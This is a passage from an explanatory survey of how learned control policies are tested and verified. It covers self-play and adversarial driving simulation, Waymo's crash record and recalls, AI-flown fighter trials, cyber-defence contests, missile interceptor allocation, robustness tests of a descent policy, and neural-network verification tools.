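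Learned traffic models can also control the other cars in a simulation. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) found that they caused far fewer collisions than replaying recorded traffic when the tested car departed from the recording. The models that imitated recorded traffic best did not always react best, probably because recordings contain few examples of how people respond to unusual driving.

Testing policies that steer from camera images poses a further problem, because the simulator has to draw views from places where the recording car never went. Li and colleagues measured how well UniAD, a driving model, detected objects in such images. It scored 0.380 on real images, 0.265 on simulated images from the recorded path and 0.242 on simulated images from three metres to the side. Most of the drop came from the switch from real to simulated images. Their simulator also flags when the car has strayed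 too far for the images to be reliable, so testers can treat failures there with caution.

### What did GIGAFLOW achieve?

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving policy trained without any recordings of human drivers. The Apple team built a simulator called GIGAFLOW, in which the policy learns by driving among copies of itself. The simulator runs 38,400 worlds at once with up to 150 road users in each, and one small network controls every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian. In under ten days on eight graphics processors, these simulated road users covered a total of 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving.

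The agents earned rewards for reaching their destinations and lost points for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights and jerky driving. The researchers chose the size of most of these rewards and penalties at random for each agent, so that the shared policy would learn to deal with more than one kind of driver. Some agents drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few would drive against the traffic. Each agent had access to its own reward settings but not to those of other agents. The researchers also made up to 5% of agents occasionally fail to detect other vehicles, and up to 10% brake suddenly for no reason.

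They then tested the policy on three benchmarks without training it on any of their driving data.

| Benchmark | Test | GIGAFLOW's score | Best earlier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Routes of several minutes with staged hazards | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan | Short scenes based on real recordings | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | Eight-second scenes based on real recordings | 99.2 | 94.3 |

The CARLA result is weaker evidence that the policy can handle unfamiliar roads, because the policy was trained on altered versions of CARLA's maps. The researchers devised the overall Waymax score themselves, combining progress with collision and off-road rates.

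In Waymax, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. The researchers reviewed them all and judged only five to be avoidable and the policy's fault, so counting every collision against the policy would have overstated its avoidable collisions by a factor of 37. In 78 others, the scene began with the policy's car already in a collision, typically with a pedestrian. Simulated cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model caused the remaining 104, some by swerving straight into the policy's car.

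The GIGAFLOW policy drove an average of more than 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years, between incidents, defined as any collision or departure from the road. For comparison, the researchers cite a US average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres for human drivers.

But the test conditions were much easier than real traffic. All 50 drivers in each world were copies of the same policy, set to drive cautiously. The researchers removed the random errors in vehicle motion used in training, restored normal traffic lights, and made each vehicle appear slightly larger to the others, which left more room between them.

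The Waymax scenes total about 98 hours of driving, so five avoidable collisions are about one every 20 hours. This rate doesn't represent ordinary driving either, because the scenes include many merges, turns and crossings, and faulty sensor data contributed to some of the collisions. But the two rates differ by a factor of nearly 8,000, which suggests that the 3 million kilometre figure depends heavily on who else is on the road.

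GIGAFLOW also leaves out most of perception. The policy receives the positions, sizes and speeds of nearby vehicles directly, whereas a real car has to work them out from cameras and other sensors. The simulator doesn't explicitly model vehicles hidden behind others, and its rewards don't cover school buses or a police officer directing traffic. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that researchers must transfer such policies to the physical world before anyone can make claims about them there.

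Later work has addressed some of these gaps. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends self-play to policies that drive from simple rendered images. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) adds a little human driving data, which may help because copies of one policy can settle on habits that people don't share. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports an attempt to reproduce GIGAFLOW's results with open software, as a step toward driving in the Estonian city of Tartu. The resulting policies performed worse than GIGAFLOW's, but their training also differed in major ways, so this does not show that the original result was wrong.

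### Can simulated traffic be trained to cause crashes?

Ordinary traffic rarely produces the encounters in which a good policy fails. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the traffic instead of the car under test. They started with simulated vehicles that drive like the people in recorded data. At dangerous moments, a trained network sets the probability that the most threatening vehicle will make a hostile move, such as a sudden cut-in. The other vehicles still drive naturally.

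Training the network was difficult because dangerous events are rare in driving. In a simpler task where the goal was only to cause crashes, ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress. The network learned the task when Feng and colleagues discarded 99.3% of the steps and trained it only on the critical moments.

The test used importance sampling to keep the hostile traffic from inflating the crash rate, weighting each crash by how likely human drivers were to make the same maneuvers, relative to the test traffic. If people make a certain cut-in once in 10,000 opportunities and the test produces it half the time, a crash that follows counts as 0.0002 of a crash. These weights vary less than those used to evaluate a new policy from old logs, because the test changes the traffic's behavior at only a few moments.

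Feng and colleagues checked the weighted estimate on simulated 400-metre highway drives. Crashes were about 20,000 times as common in the hostile traffic as in natural traffic, but after weighting, the two rates matched. But the natural traffic produced only about 37 crashes in 234 million drives, so this check could easily have missed an error of 20%.

Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 91,000 test drives in hostile traffic, compared with 190 million in natural traffic, a reduction by a factor of about 2,100. For 25-kilometre trips, the factor was about 940. The researchers also tested a real car running the open-source driving software Autoware on two closed tracks, with virtual vehicles around it. These tests needed 156 and 117 runs, compared with an estimated 25 million and 21 million in natural traffic. The researchers base their claim that the method is 1,000 to 100,000 times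 faster on these comparisons, which exclude the work of training the traffic.

Feng and colleagues varied the road layout and the behavior of other vehicles, but not the weather or other conditions. The estimate also depends on how closely the simulated drivers match real ones.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, have since used this approach in a fuller test of Autoware's latest version. They first gave it a simulated driving exam covering 14 skills, with three runs of each test case. A single collision meant failing that skill, and Autoware passed six of the 14. It had no collisions in 36 cut-in cases, but it reacted more strongly than necessary in 81% of them. When a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, it collided in 79% of cases.

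Liu and colleagues tested Autoware in hostile traffic and estimated that it would crash about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as a human driver. They had checked that their simulated human drivers crashed about as often as real ones in Michigan, 2.93 times per million miles against 3.00. The test also exposed a previously unknown fault that made Autoware stop unexpectedly at some roundabouts, and its developers then fixed it. Liu and colleagues caution that Autoware may not perform as well as commercial systems such as Waymo's.

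### How often do driverless cars crash?

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its number of crashes with an estimate of the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The table gives crash counts derived from Waymo's published figures, with 95% confidence intervals from the exact Poisson method that Waymo uses.

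| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 (0.002 to 0.03) | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.37) | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | about 183 | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.78) | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo had three crashes with a serious injury or death, while human drivers would have had about 58. If the human figure is correct, the reduction is probably between 85% and 99%, even with so few Waymo crashes.

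That figure comes from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles on similar roads, excluding freeways, and Waymo adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The adjustment matters because the human rate of serious crashes is nearly four times as high in the San Francisco benchmark as in the Phoenix one. Waymo also raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for the estimated 32% not reported to police. It doesn't correct the human rates for crashes where someone was seriously injured or an airbag deployed, so those may be too low. Waymo counts its own crashes regardless of who was at fault.

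Waymo's cars are newer than most, but this explains little of the difference between their safety record and that of human-driven cars. An insurance study described in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) compared claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with those for recent human-driven cars with driver-assistance features. Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims.

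These results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the surface streets where they operate. They are weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, because Waymo has not disclosed how much of its driving software it trained that way. The self-driving truck company PlusAI (2026) is more open about using self-play reinforcement learning. Its planner generates several possible paths, and a separate safety layer checks them for collisions and other hazards before the truck follows one. For both companies, a good road record would be evidence about the whole system.

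Waymo also hasn't driven enough miles to show whether its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. It has almost reached the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but that figure assumes no deaths, and Waymo's table combines deaths with serious injuries, so it doesn't show whether anyone died. The US rate in that calculation, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, implies about three deaths over this distance. If none of Waymo's three serious crashes was fatal, its death rate could be as high as about 1.1 per 100 million miles. If one was fatal, that upper limit rises to about 1.7.

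Waymo's mileage combines the records of different policies, because its software kept changing as the miles accumulated. It had driven about 171 million miles by the end of 2025 and added about 100 million in the next six months. An update could introduce a rare fault that would take a long time to show up in the combined record.

### Why did a software fix not stop cars from passing school buses?

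Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, but Waymo's cars drove past such buses in Atlanta and Austin. Waymo said it had fully deployed corrective software by 17 November 2025. In December it issued a formal recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles according to *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026).

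The violations continued, and on 6 November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents occurred after the software fix. The fix therefore did not eliminate the problem, but it may still have reduced the rate of violations, because Waymo's cars were also driving many more miles and probably met more school buses. To judge the fix, investigators need the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus.

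Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions from these violations, so they would not appear in its crash statistics. Testing whether the car obeys the rule would detect them. But showing with 95% confidence that a car illegally passes fewer than one in 1,000 stopped buses takes about 3,000 encounters without a violation. Those encounters would have to include the different roads, lighting and bus positions that the car will meet.

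Waymo's driving software has also failed on freeways. In June 2026 the company recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis because their software could not reliably recognise construction zones and ramp closures, according to ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). Some had driven into closed zones in San Francisco and Phoenix. California's Department of Motor Vehicles also barred Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways, as The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* describes. Three cars had entered restricted construction zones near Burlingame, and another had tried to get past a highway patrol car holding back traffic. Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, so its published comparison does not show how safely its cars drive on them.

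## How are learned policies tested in air combat, cyber defence and missile defence?

A learned policy for air combat or missile defence may not be used against a real enemy until a war begins, so its developers have to rely on simulators and staged encounters. Militaries keep many of the results secret. The published results are stronger evidence that the systems operate safely than that they would beat an opponent who had studied them.

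### What did the AlphaDogfight Trials test?

In 2019 and 2020 the US defence research agency DARPA held a contest in simulated dogfighting, or close-range combat between fighter aircraft. Eight teams each built an agent to fly an F-16. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), in *AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe how the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator and a series of practice opponents. The simplest flew straight and level, and others followed rules, such as slowing down suddenly to make a pursuer overshoot. The most advanced had trained by self-play against its earlier versions, facing the stronger ones more often.

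The laboratory gave the teams its practice opponents in advance, so beating them was weak evidence of how an agent would handle an unfamiliar opponent. The later rounds, in which the teams' agents fought each other, were a better test. In the final, Heron Systems' agent beat Lockheed Martin's by 16 kills to 4. It then won all five fights against an experienced F-16 pilot, who flew using a virtual-reality headset.

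Heron trained its agent with deep reinforcement learning, according to The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020). *AI Versus Ace* reports that the agent trained in four billion simulated dogfights.

A 5–0 result is not conclusive, because an agent that wins only 55% of its fights has a 5% chance of winning five in a row. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes Lockheed Martin's agent, which switched between several learned policies, each specialised for one part of a fight. It beat a graduate of the Air Force's weapons school 5–0, the same score Heron's agent achieved against an expert pilot, but lost heavily to Heron's agent. The scores against pilots therefore could not show which agent was stronger.

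The pilot facing Heron's agent may also have started to adapt. The agent won the early fights quickly with accurate shots as the two aircraft closed head-on. DeMay and colleagues note that in the fifth fight the pilot survived these passes by maneuvering aggressively out of the agent's plane of motion, and the fight lasted much longer. He still lost, and the match ended there, so it did not show whether he would have found a way to win with more fights.

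The simulated fights were also much easier than real combat. *The intersection between Machine Learning & Guidance, Navigation, and Controls (GNC)* (Hussain, Gaudio and colleagues, 2021) describes the task as one-on-one and guns-only, with no noise in the data. DeMay and colleagues list perfect information about the state of the fight among the simulation's unrealistic features. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) quotes the programme manager saying that the agent consistently beat the pilot "in this limited environment".

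### What happened when the agents flew a real jet?

DARPA and the US Air Force next put learned agents in the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16 at the Air Force Test Pilot School. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that the agents used in simulation had not learned the limits that keep a pilot from breaking the aircraft, or the rules for combat training. Developers added structural limits before the agents flew.

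The Air Force Research Laboratory describes early flights in which the real X-62A flew against simulated opponents, so that testers could check the agents' control of the aircraft without risking a collision. In September 2023 the X-62A began flying against a crewed F-16. Testers had it fly defensively at first and then attack, and it started some fights at a disadvantage. The two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour.

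Two pilots sat in the X-62A and could disconnect the agent at any time. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that they never had to during the dogfights. Officials refused to say how often the X-62A won, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the outcome is classified. DARPA's programme manager said the purpose was to show that such agents could be tested safely in air combat.

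The results are good evidence that the testing process was safe, although they cover few flights. Defense News counts 21 between December 2022 and September 2023, while Air & Space Forces Magazine puts all 21 before the dogfights began. They provide little evidence about the failure rate of any one agent. Even if one unchanged system had flown 21 independent flights without a takeover, the chance of needing one could still be as high as 13% per flight. In practice, the team altered more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights, and the pilots switched between several agents in the air.

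Air & Space Forces Magazine describes agents that earned rewards over "billions" of simulated runs, which is reinforcement learning, but it does not identify each agent's training method.

In September 2024 another team used the X-62A to test software that keeps an aircraft within safety limits whoever is flying it, a form of runtime assurance. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that the software passed all 14 planned tests, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. Because a human pilot gave the commands, the tests evaluated the safety software but not a learned policy.

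### Have later flights come closer to real combat?

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists what work on the X-62A had left out, including real-world sensors, uncooperative adversaries and missions other than air-to-air combat. Flights since then have begun to address the lack of real-world sensors.

In May and June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the defence company Helsing flew Helsing's agent, Centaur, on three flights in a Gripen E fighter. The flights tested combat beyond visual range, where pilots rely on sensors because they can't see each other. On the third flight, Centaur faced a crewed Gripen D and used data from the Gripen E's own sensors, according to Breaking Defense. The War Zone's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* explains that Centaur controlled the maneuvers and signalled to the pilot when to fire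 simulated weapons. A safety pilot was ready to take over.

Airframer reports that the testers also changed speeds, angles and starting positions, and Airforce Technology adds that they varied the command-and-control data. This variation makes the flights a useful test of robustness, because a response rehearsed for one opening would not have worked in every flight. Saab (2025) called the flights successful but gave no tally of wins and losses. According to Helsing's website, as cited in GovConExec's *Saab Tests Helsing's AI Agent in Gripen E Fighter Jet*, Centaur learned by reinforcement learning.

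Saab has since flown its own agents in the Gripen E, again in combat beyond visual range. Halldale Group's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* (November 2026) describes them as using "various AI techniques". They trained for millions of simulated hours and learned from results measured against set objectives, which sounds like reinforcement learning, but Saab has not confirmed this.

The X-62A began using live sensor data in April 2026. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reports that an infrared sensor tracked a T-38 jet and an agent used the data to steer the X-62A into position, completing 27 intercepts in eight flights. The Air Force has not published the number of attempts or how hard the T-38 tried to get away, so the 27 intercepts don't give a success rate. Separate flights tested safety rules intended to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their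 operators.

In July 2026 DARPA (2026) announced that an agent had flown one of the standard F-16s that the Air Force is converting under its VENOM programme. A pilot stays on board and can switch between human and AI control. The conversion leaves the jet's core software unchanged, which should make it easier to test agents on more aircraft. DARPA plans to use the converted jets for multi-aircraft combat beyond visual range, but its announcement was about whether the aircraft can host an agent and did not mention an opponent.

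| Test | Opponent | Reinforcement learning? | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight final, 2020 (Heron) | Other agents, then an F-16 pilot, all in simulation | Yes | 16–4 against Lockheed Martin, 5–0 against the pilot |
| X-62A dogfights, 2023 | Crewed F-16 | Yes, judging by the description of training | No takeovers; wins and losses secret |
| Gripen E with Centaur, 2025 | Crewed Gripen D | Yes, according to Helsing | Completed maneuvers and firing cues; no score |
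| X-62A intercepts, April 2026 | T-38 target | Not confirmed | 27 intercepts; attempts not given |
| VENOM F-16, 2026 | None named | Not confirmed | Agent controlled the jet in flight |
| Gripen E with Saab's agents, 2026 | None named | Not confirmed | Agents controlled the jet in combat scenarios; no score |

### Has an air combat agent faced an opponent who adapts?

None of these published tests gave an opponent time to study one frozen agent and look for a weakness. Pilots adapt during a fight, but finding a reliable way to beat an agent usually takes repeated attempts, as it did against KataGo.

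A stronger test would have the same pilots fight one unchanged agent repeatedly, with access to recordings of earlier fights and a reward for winning. Suppose the agent wins 80% of fights against pilots who are new to it and 50% once they have learned how it fights. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, testers would need about 36 fights at each stage. Switching agents between fights, as the X-62A's pilots did, helps testers compare agents but gives the opponent less chance to learn how any one of them behaves.

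Testers could also train an attacker against the frozen agent in a simulator, then have a pilot try the attacker's tactics in the air. The simulator might be wrong about what the aircraft or its sensors can do, so a tactic that works there is unconfirmed until someone flies it. Safety rules limit what pilots can try in practice fights, so the most dangerous tactics may be testable only in the simulator.

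The U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School's *Techniques and Frameworks for Testing AI Control of Aerospace Vehicles* invites outside researchers to work on this kind of problem and calls better test methods a critical need.

### How do researchers test cyber defenders?

A cyber defence policy monitors for signs of intrusion and chooses responses, such as inspecting a computer, removing malicious software or restoring the machine from a clean copy. Many researchers train these policies in CybORG, a simulator that Australian defence scientists developed. CybORG is the basis of the CAGE challenges, public contests run by a defence research partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States.

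In the second challenge, in 2022, the defender protected a network of 13 machines in three sections. One scripted attacker had the network's layout and went straight to the most important server. Another explored the network and took over one section at a time. For each step that the attacker controlled a machine, the defender lost 0.1 points if it was an ordinary user's machine and 1 point if it was an important server. The defender lost 10 points whenever the attacker disrupted the most important server. It also lost 1 point for restoring a machine, because restoring interrupts legitimate work.

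These penalties make the total score hard to interpret. A score of −10 could mean that the defender restored ten machines and prevented all disruption, or that it restored none and the attacker disrupted the key server once. An operator might accept the first result but not the second, so testers should report disruptions and unnecessary restorations separately.

A defender can also score well against fixed attackers by recognising which one it faces. For the first challenge, *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (Foley, Hicks and colleagues, 2022) trained a specialist policy against each attacker and a controller to choose between them. This is a sensible way to win the contest, but a real attacker may behave like neither of the attackers used in training.

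In *Beyond CAGE* (Wolk et al., 2022), all the defenders, including one that had placed second in the second CAGE challenge, did worse on networks that differed from the training network. They also did worse against an unfamiliar attacker, even though its strategy was less efficient than the ones they had trained against. A weaker attacker can therefore be a harder test, as a weak Go player was for KataGo.

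Many cyber defence policies receive the network as a fixed list of machines, so adding or moving a machine changes what each input means and can make the policy fail. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (King, Bowman and Huang, 2025) instead represents the network as a graph of machines and their connections. Its policies could defend simulated networks that they were not trained on. The fourth CAGE challenge varied the network between episodes and divided its defence among several agents.

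Moving to a real network is also difficult because actions there take varying amounts of time and sometimes fail, and alerts include many false alarms. Researchers can study some of these problems on an emulated network, which runs real software on virtual machines. *Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Li, El Rami and colleagues, 2023) used data from an emulated network to generate a faster simulator, and agents trained in the simulator then worked on the emulated network without retraining. This result is encouraging, but the final test used the same network that the simulator came from. An emulated network also has no real employees, who sometimes behave in unusual but harmless ways that a defender must learn to leave alone.

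### Why can a good shot lose a missile defence engagement?

A missile defence has a limited stock of interceptors, and the attacker may send missiles in several waves. The defender must decide how many interceptors to fire at the current wave and how many to save. Bertsekas, Homer and colleagues (2000) used an early form of reinforcement learning for this problem in *Missile defense and interceptor allocation by neuro-dynamic programming*.

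In their model, the main part of the state, $i$, lists the surviving assets of each type, such as cities and airfields, along with the interceptors and missiles that remain. The rest of the state is the current wave $a$, which gives the number of missiles heading for each asset. The defender chooses $d$, the number of interceptors to assign to each asset. The lowest expected loss from state $i$ is

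$$\bar{J}(i) = \sum_a P(a \mid i)\,\min_d\,\mathbb{E}\left[\,g(i,i') + \bar{J}(i') \mid i, a, d\,\right].$$

Here $g(i,i')$ is the value of the assets destroyed in this wave, and $\bar{J}(i')$ is the expected loss from the state that follows. Solving the equation exactly requires finding $\bar{J}$ for every state, which quickly becomes impractical.

Suppose there are three types of asset, with four of each, and at most 20 interceptors and 20 missiles. With one type of interceptor and one type of missile, the number of possible values of $i$ is

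$$5^3 \times 21 \times 21 = 55{,}125.$$

With three types of each and up to 20 of every type, it is

$$5^3 \times 21^3 \times 21^3 \approx 10.7 \text{ billion}.$$

The current wave adds many more states. If the attacker can launch up to five missiles at once and all 12 assets are standing, there are 6,187 possible waves with one type of missile and 749,397 with three types. Bertsekas and colleagues therefore used simulated battles to train a neural network, and separately a simpler formula, to estimate $\bar{J}$.

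A small example shows why the estimate of future losses matters. Suppose a defender has two interceptors, each with a 70% chance of stopping a missile. One missile is heading for a depot worth 10 points, and a second will later head for a city worth 100. Any missile that gets through destroys its target.

| Interceptors fired at the first missile | Expected loss at the depot | Expected loss at the city | Total |
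|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 100 | 100.9 |
| 1 | 3 | 30 | 33 |
| 0 | 10 | 9 | 19 |

Firing both interceptors protects the depot best but leads to the worst overall result. A tester who graded each shot by whether it stopped its missile would therefore rank this policy highest.

The best choice also depends on how likely the second missile is. If the chance is 2%, it is best to fire both interceptors at the first missile, which gives an expected loss of 2.9 points. A policy trained on such attacks would learn to do that and do well in tests that used the same odds. An attacker who discovered this could always send the second missile, raising the expected loss to 100.9 points, about 35 times as much.

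Bertsekas and colleagues tested missile defence policies against attacks generated by a fixed random process, and the defender always knew how many missiles the attacker had left. These assumptions made it possible to train and score policies on many simulated battles, but they leave out deception and any response by the attacker to the defender's habits.

### How well did the learned allocation policies do?

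Bertsekas and colleagues kept their test problems small enough to solve exactly, so they could compare each learned policy with the best possible one. They also compared the learned policies with a simple rule that protects the most valuable assets first and limits how many interceptors it uses on the others. The rule was optimal or nearly optimal in some cases. Even where it could be improved, it sometimes beat the learned policies, although their training had started from it. Bertsekas and colleagues found that a policy could "unlearn" the rule's good features if the training settings were poorly chosen.

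This is a strong argument for including a simple rule in any test of a learned policy. Without one, a developer might see a policy improve steadily during training and not notice that it still performs worse than a rule that needs no training. In realistic problems the optimal policy is unknown, so a simple rule may be the best available comparison.

Training also tended to produce a series of policies that varied in quality instead of settling on one. To choose among them, Bertsekas and colleagues ran a few simulations of each, kept the best, and ran more simulations of those, repeating this until one remained. The extra simulations help because the policy that scores best after a few runs is often just lucky. A developer should still test the final policy on new battles, since it was chosen for its earlier scores.

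Later studies compare computed policies with the US Army's actual firing rule, which at the time was to fire two interceptors at a missile and then check the result before firing again. *An Approximate Dynamic Programming Approach for Comparing Firing Solutions* (Summers, 2017) argues that this rule would not make the best use of interceptor stocks as the Army moved to a networked defence with several layers. *An approximate dynamic programming approach for comparing firing policies* (Summers, Robbins and Lunday, 2020) reports that its computed policies did better than firing two interceptors at each missile. The comparison took place in a model, so it supports changing the rule only as far as the model's attacks and interceptors resemble real ones.

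The public can therefore read how researchers formulate the problem and train policies, and how those policies perform in simplified battles. These studies do not report a learned policy controlling real interceptors. Outsiders also lack much of the information they would need to judge such a policy, including how often interceptors hit their targets under realistic conditions, which attacks the military expects and how a system behaves when its radar is deceived. *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2025), co-written by US Army researchers, proposes a general framework for evaluating the safety and robustness of reinforcement learning.

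### What did detailed tests of one flight policy find?

Much more information is public about a policy that guides a simulated high-speed vehicle. In *Test and Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning via Robustness Testing and Explainable AI*, Raz, Nolan and colleagues (2022) studied an unpowered passenger vehicle that must make an emergency descent from an altitude of 30 kilometres to 3 kilometres as fast as possible, starting at a speed of 3 kilometres per second. Once a second, the policy chooses one of 11 values for the angle of attack, the angle between the vehicle and the oncoming air.

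The policy trained for 500,000 episodes and completed the standard descent. Raz and colleagues then changed the starting conditions, the policy's commands and its sensor readings.

| What they changed | Result |
|---|---|
| Starting altitude | All test runs succeeded only within 5% of the standard altitude |
| Starting flight path angle | Tolerated variations of up to 10% |
| Starting speed | Tolerated variations of up to 20% |
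| Command replaced for five seconds | Recovered in the first 20 seconds, failed after 25 |
| Random error in the commanded angle | No failures within 2 degrees; a failure within 4 degrees |
| False altitude reading for ten seconds | Little effect in the first 20 seconds unless the reading was at least double; failed between 20 and 40 seconds |

The altitude result is the most worrying. A 5% change is 1.5 kilometres, but starting altitudes in training had a standard deviation of 5 kilometres, so about three quarters of training episodes started outside the range in which the policy always succeeded. Training on varied conditions had not made the policy reliable across them, and testing only the standard descent would not have revealed this.

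Raz and colleagues used Latin hypercube sampling to choose combinations of starting conditions. The method divides each variable's range into as many equally likely intervals as there are tests, then takes one value from each. This spreads 50 tests evenly over each variable but still covers few of the possible combinations.

The timing results suggest that more testing would be most useful after about 20 seconds of the standard descent, when the policy's commands change frequently and disturbances began to cause failures. The policy has time to recover from an error early in the descent but may not have time to recover from the same error near the end.

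Raz and colleagues also tried to explain the policy's choices with SHAP, a method that divides a model's output among its inputs:

$$f(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i$$

Here $f(z)$ is the angle the policy chose, $\phi_0$ is a baseline, and $\phi_i$ is the contribution of input $i$. Each contribution is the average difference between the output with and without that input, taken over the possible combinations of the other inputs. Altitude had the most influence overall, followed by speed, while time and flight path angle had little. In one descent, speed contributed most when the policy steepened the dive slightly, and altitude when the policy pulled up near the end.

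This fits the finding that the policy was most sensitive to the vehicle's starting altitude. But false altitude readings early in the descent did little harm, even though altitude had the most influence on the policy's choices. According to Raz and colleagues, the results differ because a higher start changes the vehicle's motion, while a false reading changes only what the policy observes. An explanation of which inputs matter can help testers choose what to disturb, but it doesn't show whether the vehicle will recover or whether the chosen angle was good.

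For comparison, Raz and colleagues computed the best possible descent with a conventional optimisation method. That descent took 27.1 seconds, while the policy's took 35.5 seconds, or 31% longer. The best solution held the steepest available angle for more than half of the descent, whereas the policy began more cautiously. The comparison slightly favours the conventional method, which could adjust the angle continuously, while the policy could adjust it only once a second. Unlike a path computed in advance, the policy can respond to a disturbance during the descent, but in the tests this advantage shrank in the last part of the flight.

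## Can proof or runtime protection replace some of the testing?

A test shows what happened in one episode, while a proof covers every state in a chosen set, including untested ones. It establishes that property $P$ holds for every state in set $S$ if the environment behaves as model $M$ describes. People choose $S$, $M$ and $P$, so a correct proof can still be of little use if any of them is a poor choice.

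Suppose a learned policy decides when to brake a car that is driving straight toward a stationary obstacle. The state is the car's distance from the obstacle, $d$ metres, and its speed, $v$ metres per second. The brakes can slow the car by up to 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. A thousand test drives would check a thousand combinations of distance and speed, while a proof could cover every combination within a range. But the proof would assume that the brakes deliver their full force and that the obstacle stays where it is.

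### What can a tool prove about the network alone?

The simplest proofs leave out the environment and cover only the network's output for a range of inputs. *Reluplex* (2017) describes an early tool for networks made of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once a tool has fixed which units are on, the network reduces to linear equations, which are easy to solve. But 300 units have $2^{300}$, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, on-off patterns, too many to check one by one. Reluplex therefore considers a unit's two cases separately only when it has to. Its developers often found that splitting about 10% of the units was enough to settle the rest.

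They tried it on ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of the ACAS X system that Lee and colleagues stress-tested. Engineers had explored replacing its lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units. Its five inputs describe the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft, and its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and four possible turns. Earlier certification work had simulated 1.5 million encounters, but these could not rule out a wrong answer between the simulated points.

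Reluplex proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in specified situations where another aircraft is directly ahead. It took 110 hours in total to prove a property about distant, slower aircraft for 41 networks, and it ran out of time on the other four. Another property was false for 35 of the 36 networks checked. The researchers then decided the behavior was acceptable, so the property was at fault.

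Tools have since become much faster. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three tools settled all 186 of the competition's ACAS Xu questions, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47.

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, also proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, each about whether changing selected pixels could alter its answer. But it proved none of the 45 properties of some traffic-sign networks with fewer than 2 million parameters, finding counterexamples to 36 and leaving nine unsettled. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. The range of inputs also matters, because a wider range leaves more units that could be either on or off.

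The tools can be wrong. Ladner and colleagues recorded incorrect answers or missing counterexamples from eight of the 13 tools, including one from the winner. They want each tool to eventually produce a proof that another program can check.

Even a correct proof about the network covers only one decision at a time. It can show that ACAS Xu advises a turn when another aircraft is directly ahead, but not that the turn will prevent a collision.

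### How far ahead can reachability analysis look?

Reachability analysis follows the policy and its environment together. From a set of starting states, a tool computes a set containing every state the system could be in after one step. It uses that set to compute the next one, and so on:

$$\hat{X}_{t+1} \supseteq \{\,f(x, \pi(x)) : x \in \hat{X}_t\,\}$$

Here $f$ is the model of the environment and $\pi$ is the policy. If no set contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for that many steps. The sets usually include some states that the system can't reach, because the exact sets are too complicated to compute.

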